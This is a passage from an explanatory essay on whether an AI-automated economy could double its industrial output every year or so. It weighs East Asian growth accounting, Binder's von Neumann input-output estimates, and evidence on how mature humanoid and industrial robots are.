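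If Young is right, premise 2 is mostly wrong about the cause. Borrowed technology gave the East Asian economies something worth building, but most of their measured growth came from adding machines and workers unusually quickly.

Later researchers have challenged this conclusion. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002) estimated productivity from wages and the returns on capital instead of from quantities of inputs. If Singapore had added machines without improving its technology, each additional machine should have earned less. He found that returns had not fallen, and his estimate of Singapore's productivity growth exceeded the quantity-based estimates by more than 2 percentage points a year. For Taiwan the difference was about 1 point. For South Korea and Hong Kong, the two methods gave similar results, so his challenge is strongest for Singapore, where Young's finding was most surprising.

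Investment and technology are also not fully separate causes, because better technology makes investment more profitable, so a country that adopts it will buy more machines. Abramovitz made this point about catch-up growth, and Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (1997) proposed crediting technology with the investment it brings about. In the standard model, capital eventually grows as fast as output, so a 1 per cent rise in productivity eventually raises output per worker by 1/(1 − a), or about 1.4 per cent, where a is capital's share of income. This correction would raise productivity's contribution in South Korea from 1.7 points to about 2.4, still less than a quarter of the total.

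In *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth Theory*, Richard Nelson and Howard Pack (1999) make a more basic objection, arguing that Asian companies had to learn to run industries that were completely new to them, and that investment would soon have stopped being profitable if they hadn't. The usual formula assumes that machines can replace workers fairly easily. If they can't, adding so much capital per worker should have made each machine much less valuable, and since it didn't, technology would have to have been improving faster than Young estimated.

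For China, estimates depend even more on the method. *Gold into Base Metals* (Young, 2003) argues that official statistics understated inflation and so overstated growth, and estimates that productivity outside farming grew only 1.4 per cent a year from 1978 to 1998. *Understanding China's Growth* (Xiaodong Zhu, 2012) attributes more than three-quarters of growth in output per head between 1978 and 2007 to productivity. The results differ partly because Zhu credits productivity with the investment it brings about and covers the whole economy, so his figure includes the gain from moving people off farms. That gain came from market reforms and migration as well as from foreign technology.

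These disputes leave the exact shares uncertain, especially for Singapore and China. But for South Korea, large increases in capital and labour account for most of the growth under several methods. Borrowed technology was probably necessary to keep that investment worthwhile, but it alone would not have produced growth of 10 per cent a year.

South Korea's example helps the case for an industrial explosion because it suggests that output can rise very quickly when capital and labour rise together. This differs from the usual argument that adopting designs is faster than inventing them. In Young's data, South Korea's capital stock grew by around 13 per cent a year, doubling in less than six years, while the workforce also expanded.

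Paul Krugman's *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994) compared East Asia with the Soviet Union, which also grew quickly by moving people into industry and investing heavily, and then stagnated. A country can't keep doubling the share of its population with jobs, but an economy that could build its own workers wouldn't face that limit.

### The precedent and its limits

In their debate about AI and growth, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how much East Asia's rapid growth should affect our expectations. Besiroglu defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. He cites double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea as evidence that we should not dismiss explosive growth as nearly impossible from the start. Clancy accepts that these cases make another acceleration more plausible, but replies that economists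 do not usually attribute them to a sudden increase in the supply of intelligence, which is what AI would bring.

Growth accounting weakens Clancy's reply, because a sudden increase in workers and machines did help cause East Asian growth, and AI-controlled robots would provide both. Growth accounting also weakens one of his reasons for thinking explosive growth would be extraordinary. He calculates that growth of 20 per cent a year per head would compress about 90 years of technological progress into a decade. That would follow if all the growth came from new technology, but much of South Korea's did not. Besiroglu's precedent is still limited, because even the fastest of these economies grew at about half the rate he is trying to make plausible.

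The comparison also becomes weaker when applied to the whole world, because the leading economies have no richer economy to imitate. Average world output per head, adjusted for price differences, is a little more than a quarter of the US level, so raising everyone to the US level would multiply world output by less than four, or slightly under two doublings. Forethought's suggested gain from better-run firms is also one-off catch-up growth. If industry doubled every year, these opportunities would run out within a few years, and further growth would have to come from more copies or new inventions.

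The East Asian economies also relied on the rest of the world. South Korean and Taiwanese companies bought much of their machinery from Japan and the United States, and paid for it by exporting to richer customers. Japan imported nearly all its oil and, by the 1970s, nearly all its iron ore. It could build steel mills quickly because mines in Australia, Brazil and India could supply them.

Abramovitz describes a similar problem in explaining why other countries took so long to catch up with the United States. Between 1870 and 1929, many of the most productive technologies needed large markets and plenty of land, timber and minerals. European countries and Japan had less of these than the United States, so they benefited less from American methods. Japan later overcame its shortage of raw materials through trade, but the world as a whole could not overcome a shortage that way.

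## How fast an automated economy could grow with fixed designs

No economy has ever manufactured its own workers, so we can't learn from history how fast an economy could grow by copying alone. Researchers can instead calculate a rate from what factories, mines and power plants need today. The most detailed calculation is in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. His calculation is the strongest support so far for premise 3, that an automated economy could expand by building more of what already exists.

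### Leontief's tables

Binder starts from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. The column for cars, for example, lists the steel, glass, electricity and everything else that car makers buy in a year. Dividing each entry by the value of the cars made that year gives the amount of each input used per dollar of cars.

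The recipes depend on each other. Car makers need steel, steel mills need electricity, and power companies need steel. An economist can follow these links to work out how much steel the whole economy needs to deliver a given number of cars, including the steel that suppliers use. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and according to Binder he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used his method to study how quickly industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

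The basic table covers materials that an industry uses up within the year. Calculating growth also requires each industry's capital intensity, which is the value of equipment and structures it needs per unit of yearly output, and how fast the equipment and structures wear out.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest steady rate at which an economy with fixed production methods can grow if it reinvests all its output. Economists call this rate the von Neumann growth rate.

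In a hypothetical economy that makes only metal and machines, a workshop needs $1 of equipment and $0.50 of metal to make $1 of machines a year. Metal production needs $2 of equipment per dollar of yearly output, so the $0.50 of metal takes another $1 of equipment. In total, $2 of equipment produces $1 of new machines a year, a return of 50 per cent. If a tenth of all equipment wears out each year, 40 per cent is left for growth, and the economy doubles in about 1.7 years.

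With hundreds of industries, the calculation has the same structure:

x = A x + D x + g B x

Here x is the list of every industry's output. A x is the materials that industries use up, D x is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and B x is their stock of equipment and structures. An economy growing at rate g must add g B x to that stock each year. These uses take up all output, leaving nothing for consumers or exports. Under ordinary conditions, the von Neumann rate is the only value of g that allows every industry to have positive output. The solution also fixes the size of each industry relative to the others. An economy with different proportions has too much of some goods and too little of others, so it can't grow this fast until those proportions change.

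Each recipe also includes hours of human work, which no industry produces. If each dollar of output takes a fixed number of hours and the workforce grows by 0.5 per cent a year, output can grow by only 0.5 per cent a year. Binder notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

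If robots and computers could do all the work, hours of work would become the product of two more industries, and the equation would apply without any new ideas. But if people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates that production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers, because everyone released from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. This assumes that a former truck driver or accountant could do whatever work remained.

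### Time lost to construction

The equation leaves out the construction lag, the time between committing materials to a plant and the plant's first output. It assumes that new equipment starts work the moment a factory makes it.

Suppose an economy makes only machines, and each dollar of machines makes k dollars of new machines a year. Without a lag, the economy grows at rate k. With a lag of T years, the machines that start work today came from the stock of T years ago, which was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT). The growth rate must therefore satisfy

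g = k × e^(−gT)

Because g is on both sides, we have to find it by trial. With k = 0.8 a year, the results are:

| Lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.9 years |
| Half a year | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Two years | 0.38 | 1.8 years |

A two-year lag adds only about one year to the doubling time, because the economy keeps starting new machines before the earlier ones are ready. But lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. If k doubled to 1.6, the growth rate would double without a lag, but rise by about 65 per cent with a half-year lag and 44 per cent with a two-year lag.

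Binder points out that the relevant lag is about half the construction time, since builders use materials gradually and install some just before the plant opens. A half-year lag therefore corresponds to a one-year project. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder uses separate lags for structures and equipment, which each make up about half the capital in a fast-growing economy. With a half-year lag for both, growth in his full model falls from 0.79 to 0.58, almost the same as in the one-product example. With a two-year lag for structures and a half-year lag for equipment, it falls to 0.46.

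### The estimate for the United States

Binder uses the US tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, and keeps the 398 sectors for which the government tracks both a product and the industry that makes it. He adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power plants because private industry depends on them.

He also has to add robot making and AI data centres, two industries for which the government has no figures. In his central case, a robot costs $30,000, less than a third of Forethought's price. Each robot replaces about four full-time workers because it works almost without a break. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers.

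The table gives his annual growth rates at three levels of plant use. The middle column is for plants that run day and night but stop for maintenance, as they might in a war. The right-hand column is for plants that never stop, which is a theoretical limit.

| Included in the calculation | Current hours | Day and night, with stops | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
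| Also the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Also construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Resulting doubling time | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns, so he gives a doubling time of about a year. The lags are six months for structures and one month for equipment. Like Forethought's estimate, his depends heavily on working hours, and US industry as people run it today would take a year and a half to double. Longer hours might also wear machines out sooner, but Binder assumes that equipment ages with time, not use. If it aged with use, he says, the rates would be about 2.5 percentage points lower in the middle column and 9 points lower in the right column, which would not change the result much.

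The cost of replacing workers matters more. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the rate in the middle column would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 before accounting for the mining costs and lags. The doubling time would rise from under 11 months to 18, though growth would still be far faster than any on record. A cut of about 40 per cent in the growth rate is hard to reconcile with Binder's later claim that a tenfold cost increase would hardly matter. Computing needs are especially uncertain because his figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of the computation needed to match a human brain, and Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Replying to readers as djbinder, Binder accepted that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a great deal, but he expected further research to bring them down quickly.

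The United States doesn't seem unusual. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 sectors. He discarded the results for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of data problems. The other 16 range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with an average of 0.54, which is also the US figure on these tables. These rates leave out robots, mining costs and lags, so the comparable figure in the US table is the 0.61 at the top, not 0.59. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is missing because Binder could not find reliable data.

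All these rates assume that nobody consumes any of the extra output. Economists often use the formula (g − ρ) / η to estimate growth when people choose how much to reinvest. Here g is the growth rate if everything is reinvested, ρ is how much people discount the future each year, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 0.10 and η at 1.5, growth of 0.59 falls to about 0.33. Binder's illustration gives 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years. He thinks competition would push investment higher. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

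### The first doubling would take longer

The growth rates above are for an economy whose industries are already in the proportions that allow the fastest growth. No economy today has those proportions. Machinery is about 1 per cent of US output, but would be 17 per cent in the fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent, and basic metals from 0.6 per cent to almost 7 per cent.

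In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long the change would take. He begins with a simplified case in which investors put a fraction f of national output each year into a separate, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If capital is worth c times yearly output, the new sector becomes as large as the old economy after

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + g × c / f)

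With g = 0.6 and c = 3, the economy doubles in 4.5 years if investors contribute 13 per cent of output, roughly what Americans now invest in structures, equipment and housing. If they contribute only 0.1 per cent, it doubles in 12.5 years. (Binder's rounded figures are five and twelve.) An investment 130 times smaller delays the doubling by only eight years because the automated sector generates most of its own growth.

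Binder's main calculation follows 71 US sectors and lets a planner choose what each one builds, provided people never consume less than they do now. Machinery and metal production double within months, partly because they start small. Utilities, which are mostly electricity, grow the most slowly of the sectors that matter because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses utility output to measure the size of the whole economy, since all production needs energy. The table shows how many years that output takes to multiply.

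| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current hours, no lags, consumption held at today's level | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Day and night, no lags, consumption held at today's level | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Day and night, half-year lag, half of output reinvested | 4.3 | 6.6 | Not given |

The last row is the most realistic. With a one-year lag and only 30 per cent of output reinvested, the first doubling would take almost seven years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent would hardly speed up growth, because machinery makers and builders could not expand fast enough to use the money.

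The slow start greatly affects how soon the economy could reach a given size. Tenfold growth would take 3.3 years if output doubled every year. If the first doubling took 4.3 years and each later one took 2.3 years, it would take nearly ten years.

Converting existing buildings would not speed up growth much either. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but people are using most of them, and a house is of little use to a steel maker. Binder finds that even unrealistically efficient conversion would save a few months at most.

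These times are still optimistic in one respect, because the planner makes the best possible choice for every industry from the first day. Real investors would compete for the same scarce machine tools and sometimes build too much of one thing and too little of another. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, and thinks factories might hire more people while the boom lasts. He also notes that early automated construction might be slower than he assumes. But industry might shift towards robots and machinery before AI can do all the work, which would shorten the transition.

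### Older designs that would grow faster

American firms chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap, so they bought a lot of machinery to save on labour. An economy with cheap robot labour would benefit from saving on machinery instead. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how fast such an economy could grow using methods that need less machinery, and he finds useful methods in old government tables.

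He calculates that, with free labour, the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Output per worker rose enormously over that time, but so did the equipment needed per unit of output, and only the equipment requirement affects the von Neumann rate. To illustrate, he compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs much more machinery. The newer mill is better for an employer paying human wages, but an economy that builds its own workers would grow faster with the older one.

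To estimate the effect, Binder combined tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and used an optimisation program to pick the best year for each product. He could compare only 97 of the 398 sectors, because most products have changed too much. Aluminium is the same product it was in 1947, for example, but an accountant's work is very different. The program has to take each recipe whole, so choosing a 1972 aluminium smelter also means using 1972 building methods. Robots and computers always use 2017 recipes. For most heavy industrial materials, the program picks recipes from the oldest tables.

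Binder also removes costs that exist only to support human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. Combining these savings with his most reliable product comparisons, which are in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, gives a growth rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling time of about seven months. If he also includes the less reliable comparisons, better management and cheaper equipment, the growth rate rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year, and the doubling time falls below five months. Overall, he estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

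An economy that could build its own workers might speed up without inventing anything, by copying known designs such as old steel mills and smelters. Binder gives a good reason to doubt that the newest technology is the best starting point, which both sides of the debate tend to assume.

However, some of these methods may be hard to revive. The suppliers have closed, the workers who knew the process have retired or died, and the drawings may be incomplete. Building the first new mill of a 1947 type might therefore be nearly as uncertain as a scale-up, although the second and third would be ordinary copies. Binder has also not recalculated resource depletion with the older recipes.

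The cheaper equipment is less clearly a form of copying. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years will wear out when the economy is about a billion times larger, so nearly all its output will come when that output is too small to matter. It makes sense to build flimsier machines at a lower price. But a turbine that lasts five years instead of thirty is a new product that somebody would have to design and test. Binder's more aggressive estimates of how far firms could go come from the AI model Claude, without measurements to support them. The seven-month figure is therefore better evidence for growth with known designs than the four-month one.

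### What industry averages leave out

Even a table of several hundred sectors averages over thousands of different products, so it may miss a part that only one company makes. When readers raised this problem about chips, djbinder doubted chips would hold growth back, but admitted he had not looked into this in detail and that a bottleneck might be "hidden within a larger sector".

His data make this quite possible. The materials in each recipe come from the detailed tables, but the government publishes capital intensity for only about 70 broad industries, so he gives each of the 398 sectors the average for its broad group. In his data, a chip factory has the same capital intensity as the rest of the electronics industry. Averaging doesn't seem to inflate the overall result, because the free-labour rate for the United States falls as sectors are merged, from 0.61 with 398 sectors to 0.57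 with 71 and 0.54 with 45. However, the 45-sector version also uses different capital data.

That comparison tests whether averaging distorts costs, but it doesn't test for bottlenecks, which limit quantity. Suppose a special bearing accounts for 1 per cent of the cost of equipment. If it became ten times as expensive, equipment would cost 9 per cent more and growth would slow slightly. But if its only maker could expand by no more than 20 per cent a year, production of every machine that needs the bearing could grow no faster until someone else copied the bearing or switched to a known substitute. Von Neumann's method can't reveal such a limit, because it assumes that every industry can grow at the common rate.

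As with chip factories, such a delay would probably matter most at the start. Binder's transition model would not capture it either, because it has only 71 sectors. The model also holds trade at its present level, so any additional machines of the kinds Americans now buy from foreign specialists would have to come from American factories, at the sector's average cost.

### Recipes at a hundred times the scale

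Binder's recipes also stay the same however large the economy gets. This is often reasonable for manufacturing, since the hundredth identical gearbox factory needs as much steel per gearbox as the first. It is less reasonable for mines and power plants, because companies usually develop the best deposits and sites first. Binder allows for this by doubling the capital that mining needs and adding the cost of replacing fossil fuels, which lowers the figure in the table above from 0.79 to 0.70. This single adjustment covers the first few doublings. At a hundred times today's output, after nearly seven, the recipes for metal and energy could be quite different.

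Binder leaves out the savings from producing at larger volumes, which could partly offset this. We can be fairly confident in his recipes for an economy two or four times its present size, but much less confident for one a hundred times larger.

In Binder's model, the economy needs a few doublings to reach the right proportions for output to double every year. He also expects AI to transform production technology within a few doublings, so the period in which industry doubles every year using only the designs of 2017 might be short or might never come. The transition estimate, about four years for the first doubling and two for the second, may be a better guide to growth by copying than the one-year figure.

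### How much weight the estimate can bear

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought podcast episode, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. The person who reposted the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but offers "very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the von Neumann rate is a maximum that depends on full automation, heavy investment and permission to build. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

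He is more confident that nobody would prevent growth once full automation was possible. He argues in his essay that if one country banned the robots, another would allow them and grow much richer. But a government could allow robots and still take years to approve each mine and power line. Binder's transition model includes construction lags of up to about a year, and permits for large projects in rich countries often take longer.

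The series has also not been peer reviewed. Binder says he wrote the appendices with a lot of AI help and that they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates moderately. His tables come from public data, so other economists could check the calculation, but a published replication would make it much more reliable. Forethought reached a similar doubling time with a simpler method, but this support is only partly independent because one of Forethought's two estimates also compares US industry's output with the value of its capital.

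The robot industry has the weakest data. Every other recipe describes something that firms were already doing in 2017, but no country has an industry that makes robots able to replace all manual workers. Binder had to assemble a recipe for it from other industries: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment, with the robots made in a plant like a car factory. If such robots need parts that nobody yet makes in quantity, or break down after a few months of heavy work, then the economy would be relying on robots that are not a known design to remove the limit on labour.

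## Whether general-purpose robots are a mature design

The copying argument depends on a general-purpose robot, meaning one that can do many different physical tasks without being rebuilt for each. If nobody has yet built one that can do the work, an industrial explosion would have to start with scale-up or invention before copying could begin.

We can call a robot mature if it can do the range of tasks that industry needs, runs long enough between failures to be worth its price, is made in volume at a known cost, and has a design settled enough that new factories can build the same model for years. Some parts of a general-purpose robot meet these criteria much better than others.

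| Part | Range of tasks | Time between failures | Volume and known cost | Settled design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | Narrow without better control | Long | Yes | Yes |
| Wheeled robots with arms | Carrying and simple handling | Little public evidence | Only in small numbers | The base, but not the arms and hands |
| Humanoid bodies | Light work, often under remote control | Little public evidence | Tens of thousands a year, many of them small models | No |
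| Human-like hands | A few tasks each | Apparently short | No | No |
| Control software | Mostly tasks it has trained on | Too short for varied work | Copies cost almost nothing | No |

### Arms and wheels

Industrial arms fail only the first test. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers made about 570,000 of them in 2025, and manufacturers commonly claim tens of thousands of hours between failures. The strongest arms lift more than two tonnes, and some models are sealed for use in foundries. But an arm usually repeats a preprogrammed motion in a cell that holds every part in the same place. Setting up the cell costs several times as much as the arm, so companies use arms mainly for repetitive tasks with little variation.

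Wheeled bases are familiar products too. Amazon operates more than a million mobile robots to carry goods around its warehouses. Wheeled robots that also have arms are newer. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that AgiBot, a Chinese company, has groups of its wheeled G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Its rival Galbot says it has successfully tested its robots on production lines at CATL, a battery maker. Not having to balance on two legs removes one cause of failure, but a wheeled robot needs a fairly smooth floor.

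### Humanoid output and prices

Humanoid robots attract the most attention because factories already have tools, doors and walkways that fit the human body. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 humanoids in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (Fortune, 2026). Epoch AI estimates production that year at about 16,000. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint Research counts more than 22,000, almost four times as many as a year earlier, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives 19,100. The counts may differ partly because sources define humanoids differently. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells half-size and wheeled models as well as full-size ones (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

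Either count implies that output is doubling about every six months, but few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint Research finds that more than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Another 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses, a total of about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent. Both figures may be right if "commercial" includes robots rented out for stage shows, which Counterpoint Research describes as a large market in China. Epoch AI calls the growth "anomalous" because most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Sales to these buyers are weak evidence of how quickly factories would order robots that could replace workers.

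Prices are falling, but the lowest are for machines that couldn't do heavy industrial work. Unitree, another Chinese company, lists its child-sized G1 at $13,500, and the American company 1X lists its household robot NEO at $20,000. Another Fortune (2026) article reports Bank of America's estimate that the parts of a Chinese-made humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Western companies were spending $90,000 to $100,000 to produce each pilot model.

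Binder's central price of $30,000 is therefore less than the parts alone cost in 2025, but it may be achievable. Even Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who is sceptical of humanoids, has said that machines which carry real loads might eventually cost a quarter as much, because today's may be about four times as large as they need to be (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). That would bring a $95,000 robot down to about $24,000.

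### Speed and uptime in factories

Most published figures on how well humanoids work in factories come from the companies that make them. The American company Figure says its robots worked ten-hour shifts, five days a week, at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months. According to Live in the Future, a website that collected such claims, the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of running time. That averages one part every 50 seconds, which is useful work if the claim is accurate. But a single robot on that schedule for all 11 months would have run for about 2,400 hours, so the schedule must have started late or the robots must have been idle for much of it. Figure has not said how many robots worked at once.

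The running time is also about a sixth of the 8,000 hours in 11 months, whereas the usual estimates of a robot's value assume that it works almost all the time. Figure may not have tried to maximise the hours in this trial, so we can't infer from it how much the robots could work, but it falls far short of demonstrating that they can work almost all the time.

Other deployments are smaller. Live in the Future reports seven of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids at a Toyota plant in Canada. Agility's factory in Oregon could supposedly make 10,000 robots a year, but it shipped about 130 in 2025. The market-research company Interact Analysis found in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* that most industrial projects were still small demonstrations, which depended mainly on government subsidies, strategic investors and partnerships with suppliers.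 It concluded that makers still struggled to build a single robot that could work without human help, repay its cost and handle several kinds of task.

Even a low failure rate can be expensive. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* explains that a factory with 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month, and that stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute. At $10,000 a minute, five hours would cost $3 million. If robots were cheap, a factory could keep spares and replace a broken robot before the line stopped. That would work for robots that carry boxes, but less well for one that fails halfway through lifting a heavy part.

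### Hands

Most industrial robots use suction cups or a parallel-jaw gripper, which has two fingers that slide together and apart, rather than anything like a human hand. Engineers developed the gripper in the 1960s, and the German company Schunk now sells more than 1,000 varieties. In September 2025, Rodney Brooks wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

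Tesla's experience with its Optimus humanoid supports him. In 2025, according to reports relayed by Electrek, the company told suppliers that some joint motors overheated, the hands could carry only light loads, and parts of the transmission wore out quickly. Tesla was testing several hand designs at the time. Particle News' *Tesla pushes back Optimus design freeze as Musk hypes robot* repeats a claim from one unnamed source in Tesla's supply chain that hands used in training to sort parcels lasted about six weeks and cost more than $6,000 each. Tesla has not confirmed this, and the source did not say how many hours a day the hands worked, but six weeks is one of very few public figures for how long such hands last.

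Optimus is not a settled design either. heise online's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders the robot was still in research and development. He planned to keep changing the hardware after production started, according to Finxter's *10,000 Humanoid Surgeons?!*. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that he expected production to begin in late July or August 2026 but called the year's output "literally impossible to predict", because the robot had 10,000 unique parts and the production line was entirely new.

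Other companies had not agreed on a design either. RoboticsTomorrow's *Humanoid Robots* (2025) found that they made most components themselves and chose very different gears and motors, especially for adult-sized robots. This diversity is normal for a young industry, but it means a company building a robot factory today can't be confident that the factory will still be making a good robot in three years.

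### Is control the missing part?

In the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that robots mainly lack a good controller. He assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. People already operate cranes, submarines and surgical robots from a distance, so he reasons that this AI could learn to do the same. He therefore treats any task a robot can do under a skilled human operator as one its body is physically capable of.

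By this standard, machines have been capable for a long time. Binder points out that operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also used them to build structures under the sea. Companies had little reason to make general-purpose versions, because a machine that needs a human operator saves no labour. More recently, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset used a NEO robot to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry. If the robot's body can fold one shirt under human control, it can probably fold others, even if today's software can't make it do so.

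Binder also argues that robots don't need humanlike hands. Some people who have lost an arm use a split-hook prosthesis, a pair of rigid fingers worked by a cable, to farm, weld and do construction work. The user can feel some tension through the cable, so the comparison slightly overstates what a gripper with no force sensor could do. But it is good evidence that an intelligent user can do a great deal with a simple tool.

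The machines also don't have to look like people. Engineers can bolt a welding torch to a robot's arm, so the robot doesn't need to grip it. Automatic screwdriving stations already detect a badly started screw from its resistance, and conveyors move parts without hands. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for people, and later ones to take more efficient forms.

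Binder divides the labour in a fast-growing automated economy into tasks to see how much of it needs hands. More than half of the labour is unnecessary or could be done remotely at a computer. Another 6 per cent is operating vehicles and machines, and 8 per cent is inspecting things or reading instruments. The remaining 33 per cent requires movement and manual dexterity. About half of this manual work is in factories, about a third is outdoors, and the rest is maintenance and repair.

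He admits that present robots can't do some of the work, such as routing a bundle of floppy cables through a machine or finding a hidden bolt by touch. He guesses that today's robots would fail at a few per cent of all tasks. People could do those tasks at first, and by his earlier calculation, leaving even one task in 20 to people would not hold back the first four doublings.

The weakest part of this case is the step from light household tasks to heavy industrial ones. Binder acknowledges that the demonstrations show little forceful work and that reliability is hard to judge from carefully arranged videos. He regards building a tougher body as ordinary engineering, since industrial arms are already strong and durable. But arms achieve this partly by being heavy and bolted to the floor, whereas a mobile robot has to carry its own weight and battery. He says he hasn't graded construction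 tasks by difficulty, as a rigorous answer would require. No general construction robot is on sale, so somebody would have to develop one.

### Brooks and the sense of touch

Brooks thinks the missing part is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles.

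Robots lack the sensors and the data to learn this skill. AI learned to recognise speech, label images and write text by training on huge collections of each. Brooks argues that this success also depended on engineers preparing the data to suit human perception, for example by splitting sound into the frequencies that matter for speech. They could do this because people had spent a century or more learning to store and transmit sound, pictures and writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back.

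Figure and Tesla have said they will train their robots largely on video of people working, which Brooks considers the wrong data. Other companies record a person steering a robot through the same short task hundreds of times. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him, on the limits of that method. The operator can't feel forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and is precise only to perhaps one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel but not to plug in a small connector.

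Brooks predicts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called robotics "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025. Both men have a commercial interest, since Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots and Nvidia sells chips to robot makers.

One reader of Brooks's essay objected that Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that factory jobs demand much more. Another reader suggested that robots could use other sensors, such as infrared or ultrasound, to make up for missing touch. Brooks said he didn't disagree, because he was criticizing training on ordinary video alone.

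One reader raised a harder objection. Sceptics once said AI could never master language without experience of the things words refer to, and perhaps enough video could replace touch in the same way. As a reason for doubt, the reader added that no dataset of hand movements is nearly as large as the text on the internet. Simulated practice might fill the gap, but one of Binder's readers said current simulators reproduce real physics too poorly for many handling tasks.

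Some evidence since then favours Binder. In 2025 Holson published a list of household tasks he thought existing robots couldn't do, and Brooks cited it in his essay. Within a few months, according to Binder, the company Physical Intelligence had demonstrated most of them with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then wrote a harder list, which Binder says remains undone. Brooks seems to have underestimated how much robots can do without touch, though a demonstration doesn't show how often the robot fails or how fast it could work all day.

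Brooks and Binder disagree less than it seems. Brooks rejects the claim that a humanoid could take over any manual job without changes to the job, and Binder expects companies to make such changes. Both think that many useful robots will have wheels and simple grippers, though Brooks expects people to still call them humanoids.

This matters because a factory that engineers have rearranged for robots is no longer a copy. Some changes would be known substitutes, such as an automatic screwdriving station in place of a worker. Others, such as cable connectors that a robot can join without a sense of touch, exist in undersea equipment but would need adapting for ordinary factories. If Brooks is right about hands, an automated economy could still expand, but it would first have to redesign many of the processes that are fixed in Binder's 2017 tables.

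### Epoch AI's estimate for 2030

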